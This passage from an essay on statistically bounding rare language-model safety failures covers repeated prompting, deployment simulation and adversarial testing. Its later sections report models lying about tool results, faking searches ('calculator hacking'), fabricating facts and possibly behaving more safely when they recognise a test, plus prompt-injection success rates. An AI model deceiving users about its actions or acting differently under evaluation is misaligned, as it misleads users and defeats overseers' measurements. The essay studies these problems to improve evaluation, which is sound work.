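The last design fails because 100 random prompts would include none of the worst 1% of prompts in 37% of tests. The best design depends on whether failures are rare on every prompt or confined to a few prompts, which the developer may not know beforehand. In *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016) analyze the same difficulty for someone searching a bag of coins for a biased one. The biased coins may be hard to find because they are scarce or behave almost like the others.

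The developer must also choose a high enough content. Both models satisfy a claim about 99% of prompts, because the claim excludes 1% of prompts and the concentrated model's failing prompts make up only 0.1%. To rule that model out, the developer would need a content above 99.9%, which requires more than 2,995 prompts even if it could see their true probabilities.

An upper bound can be much looser when it is computed from observed rates instead of the true probabilities. Basu and colleagues simulated 80 units with 20 observations each and computed a 95% upper bound on the value that 40% of the true probabilities do not exceed. The correct value was 0.433. The bound was 0.47 when computed from the true probabilities and 0.72 when computed from only the observed rates. An adjustment to the method reduced the latter to 0.668.

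### Bounds for every prompt, or a model of the spread

The counting method does not show which prompts are risky. To make claims about individual prompts, a developer can compute a separate upper bound for each one it tests. But if it tests 1,000 prompts and uses ordinary 95% bounds, about 50 of the bounds could be wrong.

Simultaneous bounds solve this by dividing the 5% risk of error among the prompts. Each bound then has a 0.005% chance of being wrong, and the chance that any of the 1,000 is wrong is at most 5%. This makes each bound much higher. For a prompt with ten outputs, all safe, the bound rises from 26% to 63%, and with 100 safe outputs it rises from 3.0% to 9.4%. Bringing all 1,000 bounds below 1% would take 986 safe outputs from each prompt, nearly a million in total.

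The highest of the 1,000 bounds is also a limit for 99% of the pool, because 1,000 random prompts almost certainly include one from the worst 1%. But this limit is loose, because the bounds are set to cover every tested prompt individually. If all 100,000 outputs were safe, it would be 9.4%, while the counting method with *c* = 1 would give about 0.35%.

Alternatively, the developer can assume that failure probabilities follow a particular distribution and use all the prompts to estimate it. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The number of failures per prompt then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The average failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt is

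*ρ* = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

Prompts have nearly the same failure probability when *ρ* is near 0, as in the uniform model, while each prompt almost always or almost never fails when *ρ* is near 1. After a prompt has produced *f* failures in *K* outputs, the developer updates the distribution of that prompt's failure probability by replacing *a* with *a* + *f* and *b* with *b* + *K* − *f*.

Suppose the average failure rate is 0.1% and *ρ* is 0.1, so *a* = 0.009 and *b* = 8.991. Under the model, 99% of prompts have a failure probability below about 2.7%. For a prompt with ten safe outputs, the model gives a 95% upper bound of 0.01% on the failure probability, compared with 26% from those ten outputs alone. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the other prompts and the assumed beta shape, and ten outputs per prompt are far too few to check that shape near zero.

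Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, estimates the distribution from the data without assuming its shape, but for normally distributed measurements rather than counts. The intervals were substantially shorter than those calculated from each unit's data alone. However, the error in their confidence level shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size, so even a huge increase in data would reduce it only a little.

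The two approaches can work together. In *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, Takeshita and Suzuki (2020) use a beta distribution to model how often different laboratories detect a contaminant, and simultaneous intervals to test whether the laboratories really differ. A developer could likewise use the beta model to describe the pool and reserve simultaneous bounds for the few prompts that matter most.

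### Why 100 outputs from each of 100 prompts are not 10,000 observations

The confidence interval for the average can also be too narrow if a developer treats repeated outputs from the same prompt as independent. Suppose it runs 100 prompts 100 times each on the concentrated model. In 90% of such tests, none of the prompts fails, so all 10,000 outputs are safe. Treating those outputs as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%, although the true failure rate is 0.1%. A bound that allows for complete dependence between outputs from the same prompt has to count each prompt once, which gives 3.0% for 100 prompts with no failures.

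When failures do occur, the variance of the average for *n* prompts with *K* outputs each is

*r*(1 − *r*)/(*nK*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*],

where *r* is the failure rate. With *K* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 10.9, so 10,000 outputs are worth about 917 independent ones. Under the uniform model *ρ* is 0 and they are worth the full 10,000. Under the concentrated model it is 1 and they are worth 100.

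Miller's 2024 paper introduced many evaluators of language models to a standard correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. A cluster is a group of related scores, such as several outputs from one prompt. With *N* scores in total, *s*ᵢ꜀ for score *i* in cluster *c* and *s̄* for the overall average, the formula is

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/*N*²) Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ꜀ − *s̄*).

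The added term compares every pair of scores within a cluster. It is large if the scores tend to be high or low together and close to zero if they are unrelated. On RACE-H, a reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question and recommends first averaging them into one score per question. Repetition then reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the answers. If the chance of a correct answer were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question would cut the variance by a third and six would cut it by five-ninths, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds.

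Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is not a good substitute. In one of Miller's examples, setting it to zero makes the model certain to succeed or certain to fail on each question, which triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature would similarly make a uniform model look more like a concentrated one.

The clustered standard error has the same weakness as the ordinary one, in that it is zero when there are no failures. It also doesn't help if the developer chooses the wrong clusters. Two later studies bootstrap their results by resampling whole prompts, which keeps each prompt's outputs together. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses this method to compare failure rates at different temperatures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden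 Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) uses 2,000 resamples, but acknowledges that its intervals ignore the further clustering of prompts that share the same underlying intent.

### What repeated prompting finds

Broadwater's method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), is named after the stress tests that engineers use to make faults in electronics appear sooner. The main experiment used about 90 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, a public safety test, with five from each of 18 risk categories. Four models answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, as in a conventional test, and then 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini graded the outputs.

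In the conventional test, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 outputs per prompt at the same temperature, Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can substantially understate risk.

The number of outputs per prompt cannot alone explain this gap, because the expected average is the same with three outputs as with 100. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since the conventional score gives half credit to an output that fails to refuse a harmful request but isn't itself harmful. But applying that scoring to the run with more outputs per prompt would give Gemma about 0.88, far below 0.978. Chance can't plausibly explain the rest, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

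The comparison between models also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS if only harmful outputs count, 11.4 times as often if missing refusals count too, and 2.5 times as often if gibberish is added. The 9,000 outputs per model come from only 90 prompts. The standard error on Gemma's 19.5% could therefore range from about 0.4 points, if every prompt had the same failure rate, to 4.2 points, if each prompt's outputs either all failed or all passed.

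Broadwater and Broadwater provide much better evidence on what repetition reveals. They ran 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 outputs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 outputs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 outputs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 outputs | 1,554 | 290 |
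| Share of prompts safe in all 5 that failed in the 150 | 16.0% | 3.8% |

The average barely changed, as theory predicts, while the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. For both models, the chance of failure varies a lot between prompts. If every prompt had a 7.5% chance of failing with Qwen, practically all of them would have failed at least once in 150 tries, but only 27% did. Some failures also came from prompts that fail only some of the time. If every failing prompt always failed, the extra outputs would have revealed almost no new ones.

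These data allow a rough check of the beta-binomial model. A beta distribution fitted to the average failure rate and the number of failing prompts in the five-output run predicts that 1,456 prompts would fail at least once in 150 Qwen outputs per prompt. The actual number was 1,554. For Gemma, it predicts about 210 and the actual number was 290, but that fit is based on only 84 failing prompts. The beta-binomial model was therefore useful for extrapolating from 5 outputs to 150, though it underestimated the number of failing prompts in both cases.

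Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a program to predict from a prompt's wording whether it would fail. Of the prompts that had been safe five times, the 10% that the program ranked riskiest for Qwen failed 40.8% of the time in the deeper run, compared with 16.0% overall. A developer can use this ranking to find failures with fewer outputs, but not to certify the pool, because the selected prompts are no longer a random sample and most of the hidden failures lay outside that 10%.

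Grading errors matter more as the number of outputs per prompt grows. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of safe outputs, 14% of perfectly safe prompts will appear to fail at least once in 150 tries. In this study, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human grader on 80% of 200 responses. Some prompts counted as failing may therefore be safe. Requiring two or three failures per prompt, as in the counting method above, would reduce that problem.

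### How many outputs until an unsafe one?

We can also express a prompt's failure probability as a waiting time. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) defines *T* as the number of outputs generated for a prompt until the first unsafe one appears. If outputs are independent and the failure probability is *p*, the chance that the first *t* outputs are all safe is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. For the uniform model, this chance is 90% when *t* is 105.

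Their aim is to predict, from a new prompt's text alone, a number *L̂* such that *T* is at least *L̂* for 90% of new prompts. The difficulty is that many prompts never fail within any affordable number of tries, so *T* remains unknown. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt their methods, known as survival analysis:

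1. A program learns from one set of prompts to predict how soon each prompt is likely to fail.
2. For a second set, the developer uses the predictions to decide how many outputs to generate per prompt. It skips some prompts at random to stay within budget.
3. The developer estimates how often a prompt fails before its predicted number, giving more weight to prompts that had a high chance of being skipped.
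4. It then adjusts the predictions until that happens about 10% of the time.

The guarantee resembles a tolerance statement with a content of 90% and a separate confidence level to account for chance in drawing the second set. However, it subtracts from the 90% an allowance that depends on the largest weight. With about 20,000 prompts in the second set and 95% confidence, the allowance is at least 3.2 percentage points, so the guaranteed share is at most 86.8%. If the largest weight is 10, the allowance rises to nearly 18 points. The prompts must be independent draws from the population the claim covers, but a prompt's outputs need not be independent of each other.

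Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 unfinished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. They had Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, generate about 30 million completions, and an automated classifier marked the toxic ones. Over five runs, the share of test prompts that stayed safe up to the predicted number of outputs remained close to 90% at every budget they tried. A simpler way of allocating the outputs gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

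The 90% is still an average over prompts and over the random sampling of each prompt's outputs. It would hold if every prompt had a 10% chance of failing too early, and also if 10% of prompts always failed too early and the rest never did. Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not apply to a selected subgroup. A developer who skips further checks on the prompts with the highest predicted numbers cannot assume that 90% of those predictions will hold.

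## Do the test prompts represent deployment?

Test prompts usually don't represent deployment, and no interval accounts for the difference. Confidence, tolerance and prediction intervals all describe the population the developer sampled, while most readers of a system card want to know about the prompts users will send.

A percentage of safe outputs may describe any of four populations:

- **The fixed test set:** the outputs that the system would give to exactly the prompts in the test.
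- **Similar prompts:** the wider, often hypothetical collection that the test prompts stand for.
- **Present deployment traffic:** the prompts that users are sending to the current model.
- **Future traffic:** the prompts that users will send to the new model after its release.

Before a release, a developer can sample the first three at best, because the fourth does not exist yet.

### From the test set to similar prompts

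Keller and colleagues call performance on the first population "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the second "generalized accuracy". Each needs its own error bar. If a developer runs *n* prompts *K* times each, then in Miller's notation the variance of the estimated failure rate is

- E[*σ*²] / (*nK*) for the fixed test set, and
- (Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*) / *n* for similar prompts.

Evaluators commonly estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*. NIST points out that the resulting interval is valid for similar prompts but too wide for the fixed set of test prompts.

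In the running example, 8 of 10,000 prompts produced an unsafe output. Suppose those 8 always fail and the others never do. The failure rate on the fixed set is then exactly 0.08%, but the failure rate for the whole pool is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.035% to 0.158%. If every prompt instead has the same small chance of failing, the fixed set and the pool have the same failure rate and the same interval.

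Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. The simplest version assumes that the log-odds of a language model answering a question correctly equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and that the difficulties follow a normal distribution. The researchers applied the method to 22 language models on three public tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, followed by averaging several answers per question and then the simple formula. The extra precision depends on the added assumptions. In safety tests, a normal distribution could describe difficulty poorly if a model fails on only a handful of prompts.

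Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one that asked whether arguments were logically valid. The AI models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their results varied more between table problems. The table task was therefore closer to the concentrated model of the previous section, and the logic task was closer to the uniform one.

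The same analysis found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers thought a GPQA-Diamond question was and how hard it was for the models. Safety staff may have similar trouble judging by eye whether their test prompts are as hard for a model as users' prompts.

### The step that no interval covers

Suppose two systems behave identically on every prompt in the test pool but differently on prompts outside it. Both would be equally likely to produce any given set of test results, and the same results would give the same interval for both. If their failure rates in deployment are far apart, that interval must be wrong for at least one of them. A larger sample or a higher confidence level would not help. Neither would a different kind of interval, because a tolerance bound covers a share of the sampled pool and a prediction bound requires future outputs to be exchangeable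 with the test outputs.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists conditions for using a test score to infer a model's performance on unseen data. Among them, the test data must be independent of the model, so that developers cannot train on it, and there must be enough of it. Of these two conditions, a confidence interval addresses only the amount of data.

A small gap in the test pool can matter a great deal. Let *w* be the share of deployment prompts that are of kinds missing from the pool. If the system fails at the rate *r*ₜ on the kinds that the pool includes and *r*ₘ on the missing ones, its failure rate in deployment is

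(1 − *w*) *r*ₜ + *w* *r*ₘ.

The running example gives an upper bound of 0.144% on *r*ₜ but no information about *r*ₘ, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If 1% of deployment prompts are of missing kinds, the failure rate in deployment could be as high as 1.14%, about eight times the bound.

If the pool includes every kind of prompt but in the wrong proportions, the developer can reweight the results. Suppose half the test prompts concern self-harm and fail 2% of the time, while the rest fail 0.02% of the time. The test average is 1.01%. If only 1% of real prompts concern self-harm, the reweighted failure rate is about 0.04%. Reweighting works only if the self-harm prompts in the test are like real ones.

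### Replaying past conversations

A more direct solution is to sample present traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close to real use as possible.
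3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and add any to the list of tracked categories.
4. Fix the grader's instructions, and use the share of replies that it flags in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare.

The fifth step is unusual because it tests whether results from one population apply to another instead of assuming they do. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others.

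Even this sample includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. The results might not hold for any of these.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts covered 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of misleading or evasive conduct, such as lying about the results of a tool. One of the nine was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the final reply in each conversation.

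OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the results until April 21, so the revised forecasts were blind to the outcome, although the team finished them after deployment.

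### The three hypotheses

The team had registered three hypotheses. The first was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would be the same as GPT-5.2's. Each forecast's score depended on how probable it made the number of cases later observed. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the data did not support the hypothesis (*p* = 0.66).

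Without the fabricated-facts category, that average would have favored the simulation, but nobody could have justified leaving the category out in advance. The simulation predicted 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 322, which was closer to GPT-5.2's rate of 268.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts, which cover nine of the categories. To turn test scores into forecasts, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models. The simulation did better in six of the nine categories, with *p* = 0.047. This is weaker evidence than the *p*-value suggests, because the team found and corrected a mistake in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation did better in eight categories, with *p* = 0.006. Williams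 and colleagues say that the final result should not count as confirmation.

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior in 0.003% or more of replies. An audit of the real conversations found no such behavior. The threshold comes from the same binomial reasoning as a confidence bound. Among 700,000 conversations, a behavior with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, and the probability that it appears fewer than 10 times is 0.5%. The team allowed for up to ten new behaviors, so the total risk of error is 5%. The calculation assumes that the audit detects any behavior that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this is one case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

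### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across the releases was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, and reusing GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

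The simulation was most useful when rates changed a lot. In 11 categories, GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of them. In the other 9 categories, it did so in only 3. For disallowed content, rates changed by that much 13 times over three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the difficult prompts' 6 misses were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not detect a change. However, a developer does not know before release which categories will change this much, so it cannot rely on the simulation only for those.

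The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the outcomes, both per 100,000 replies. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are for a sample of 200,000 conversations and account only for sampling error.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast | 95% interval | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 179–218 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 11–22 | 15.9 |
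| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 314–365 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 112–144 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 6.5–16 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1–3.6 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 0.3–4.4 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row was a success. OpenAI could have known before release that the new model would misstate tool results about three times as often. But 95% intervals calculated this way contain the later rate in only about 11 of the 20 categories, when they should contain it in about 19. Five forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

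### The largest miss

For calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast corresponds to three cases in roughly 200,000 replayed conversations, plus the half case that the team added to each count to avoid forecasts of zero. The 95% confidence interval for three cases runs from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, so the real rate was eight times the upper limit.

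Bad luck in the sample cannot explain this. If the replayed conversations had had a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, about 70 of them would have shown the behavior, and the probability of finding three or fewer would have been less than one in 10²⁵. Raising the confidence level would not have corrected the forecast either, because even a 99.9999% interval would have ended at about 11 per 100,000.

A prediction interval fails in the same way. Given three cases in the first 200,000 conversations, the upper end of a 95% prediction interval for the next 700,000 is 33 cases. The actual number was about 246. The formulas were correct, but the first 200,000 conversations came from a different population than the next 700,000.

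To find out why, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the model and the prompts the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from imperfect simulation. They could isolate the effect of changed prompts by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users. Imperfect simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

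The team suspects that the main fault was generating replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and it has since corrected this. Tools are harder to simulate because a web search gives different results a month later, and it isn't safe to let an untested model change real files.

For coding agents, the team had another language model simulate the tools and tested this on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra information. When that model had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network access, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

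### Present traffic and future traffic

The 2.5-fold error from changed prompts comes from only one pair of similar chat models a few months apart. A new product feature could change what people ask far more than it changed between those two models. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to such a change.

Traffic also changes without a new model. When the team compared misbehavior rates week by week, the median variation within one release was larger than the median difference between successive releases, although the largest differences between releases exceeded the largest variations within one. OpenAI also edited its system prompts during these periods, so users' behavior was not the only cause. The failure rate in deployment is therefore not fixed even for a single named model, and a sample from its first month may misrepresent its third.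 The team concluded that it should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

A developer could treat past forecasting errors as a sample and put an interval around the forecasting error. The study has 60 errors, from 20 categories and three releases. If they were independent, then by the 59-run rule from nuclear safety the largest, a factor of at least 21, would be a tolerance bound for 95% of errors at 95% confidence. But the errors share three releases, one list of categories and similar software, and the next release is not a random draw from past ones. A record of past errors is still a better guide to the next forecast than the sampling interval, which leaves out most of the error.

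### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors cannot see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. When two models differed, the WildChat forecasts were right about which was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

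*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). A forecast of 10 per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a real rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. In six categories related to tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat has few such conversations, and about two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages.

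Public data may work better for ranking models overall. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to check 15 models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts for any misaligned behavior. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary failures.

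### The forecasts for GPT-5.6

In July 2026 OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on conversations with GPT-5.5. It expected, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. To judge what had changed, it compared simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both would partly cancel. It forecast about 40% fewer unsafe replies on mental health, about 30% fewer false claims of finished work, and no calculator hacking. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed.

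The simulation had improved. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. The replay checks how realistic the simulation is but not whether users will send the new model the same prompts.

OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much to compare them with the new measurements. It said it would prioritize such checks in later cards, but the safe-completion and alignment sections of its September card for GPT-6 Astra do not compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts with what happened in ChatGPT. They instead report a new simulation in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's continuations (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). OpenAI cautions that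 internal work differs from customers' work, so these rates do not directly measure safety outside the company.

Even with regular checks, a simulation of this kind can measure only fairly common failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The same prompt could then have different failure probabilities in testing and in deployment, so even a random sample of real prompts would give a wrong estimate of the failure rate in deployment.

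Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are to GPT-5.2. They showed a separate copy of the model complete records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about graders or oversight:

| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
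|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The first column shows what the model could work out when asked, largely from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It does not show that, while working, GPT-5.2 considered whether it was being tested. The other columns are better evidence of that, but they miss cases where the model recognized a test and did not write it down.

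If a model behaves more safely when it recognizes a test, the test can greatly understate its failure rate in deployment. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test prompts and never fails on those. If it also produces no unsafe output on the remaining 1%, a test of 10,000 outputs gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. But only about 100 of those outputs show how the model behaves when it does not recognize a test, and 100 safe outputs give an upper bound of 3.0%.

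Simulated deployment largely solved this problem for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat. The coding simulation for GPT-6 Astra was less successful. Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed test awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The comparison therefore doesn't seem to depend on test awareness that appeared in the models' reasoning.

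Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, where Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The testing period was also short, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

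### Attackers who choose the prompts

Random sampling also fails when someone is trying to make the model misbehave. An attacker discards prompts that don't work, varies the ones that nearly do and shares the successful ones. The prompts therefore depend on the system's weaknesses and change whenever the developer fixes one, so the developer has no fixed population to sample.

When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against known attacks, Astra refused 97.3% of those in one set of prompts about high-risk biology, with a 95% interval from 95.6% to 98.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%. OpenAI had expected Sol to do badly because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which is some evidence that Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. But none of the prompts were written to defeat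 Astra itself, so the interval does not apply to the attacks that Astra will face once people have had time to look for its weaknesses.

Developers therefore also report results by attacker budget, the number of attempts an attacker may make. In OpenAI's test with conversational attackers, which adapt to the model's answers, the model passes at a budget of *n* only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether instructions hidden in documents or web pages could redirect a model. Averaged over its scenarios, the estimated chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

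The success rate for one number of attempts does not determine the rate for another. If every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success, Astra's 8.5% would imply about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 45% of the time. If the attacks always worked in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would still be 8.5% after 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than either calculation suggests.

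More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. So OpenAI expects results to vary more when there are many attempts, since both the model and the grader have to be right every time.

A developer can still calculate a valid interval if it fixes the attacker, the budget and the pool of scenarios, and draws scenarios from that pool at random. The population is then the outcomes that this attacker would achieve across the pool. The developer would need a new test for a more skilled attacker, or for the same attacker with more attempts.

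## What can a test say about failures rarer than its sample can show?

A deployed model produces far more outputs than any test contains. Users query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). A failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would not appear in about 90% of tests with 10,000 outputs, but it would occur about 10,000 times in a billion outputs. Even if the test prompts matched deployment traffic perfectly, the developer would still have to work out what a small test implies for a huge number of outputs.

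### Predicting the number of failures

Suppose a developer tests *n* outputs, finds them all safe, and predicts that the next *m* will be safe too. The prediction goes wrong if the test is clean and at least one of the next *m* outputs is unsafe. If test and future outputs are exchangeable, there is a limit on how often this can happen:

1. Take all *n* + *m* outputs together, and suppose exactly one is unsafe.
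2. It is equally likely to be any of them, so it falls among the last *m* with probability *m*/(*n* + *m*).
3. If several outputs are unsafe, the prediction goes wrong only if all of them fall among the last *m*, which is less likely. If none is unsafe, the prediction is correct.
4. The chance of a clean test followed by a failure is therefore at most *m*/(*n* + *m*).

To keep this chance at 5% or less, the developer needs at least 19 tested outputs for every future output (*n* ≥ 19*m*). A clean test of 10,000 outputs covers only the next 526. Covering the next million would take 19 million tested outputs.

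As with any prediction interval, the 5% applies to the whole procedure, not to a model that has already passed. A model that fails half the time would almost never pass a test of 19 outputs, but if it did, its next output would still have a 50% chance of being unsafe.

The same reasoning works when the test contains failures. In the running example, 8 of 10,000 outputs were unsafe, and the developer wants an upper limit for the next 10,000. The two batches are the same size, so each failure is equally likely to fall in either. If the second batch had 18 failures, the chance that 8 or fewer of the 26 total failures fell in the first batch would be 3.8%. With 17 failures in the second batch, the corresponding chance would be 5.4%. The 95% upper prediction bound is therefore 17 unsafe outputs, more than twice the number in the test.

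The upper confidence bound on the failure rate, 0.144%, corresponds to an average of about 14 failures per 10,000 outputs. The prediction bound also allows for chance in the new batch, but this matters less as the batch grows. For the next million outputs, the confidence bound corresponds to an average of about 1,440 failures, and the prediction bound is about 1,450. Even if all 10,000 test outputs had been safe, the prediction bound for the next million would be about 300 failures.

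A share that sounds tiny can still permit a large number of failures:

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Average number of unsafe outputs allowed per million | Per billion | Clean test outputs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 | 3.0 billion |

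If a developer shows that at least 99.9% of outputs are safe, as many as a million in every billion could still be unsafe. Even at a failure rate of one in a billion, a billion outputs would have a 63% chance of including at least one failure.

### The Bayesian answer

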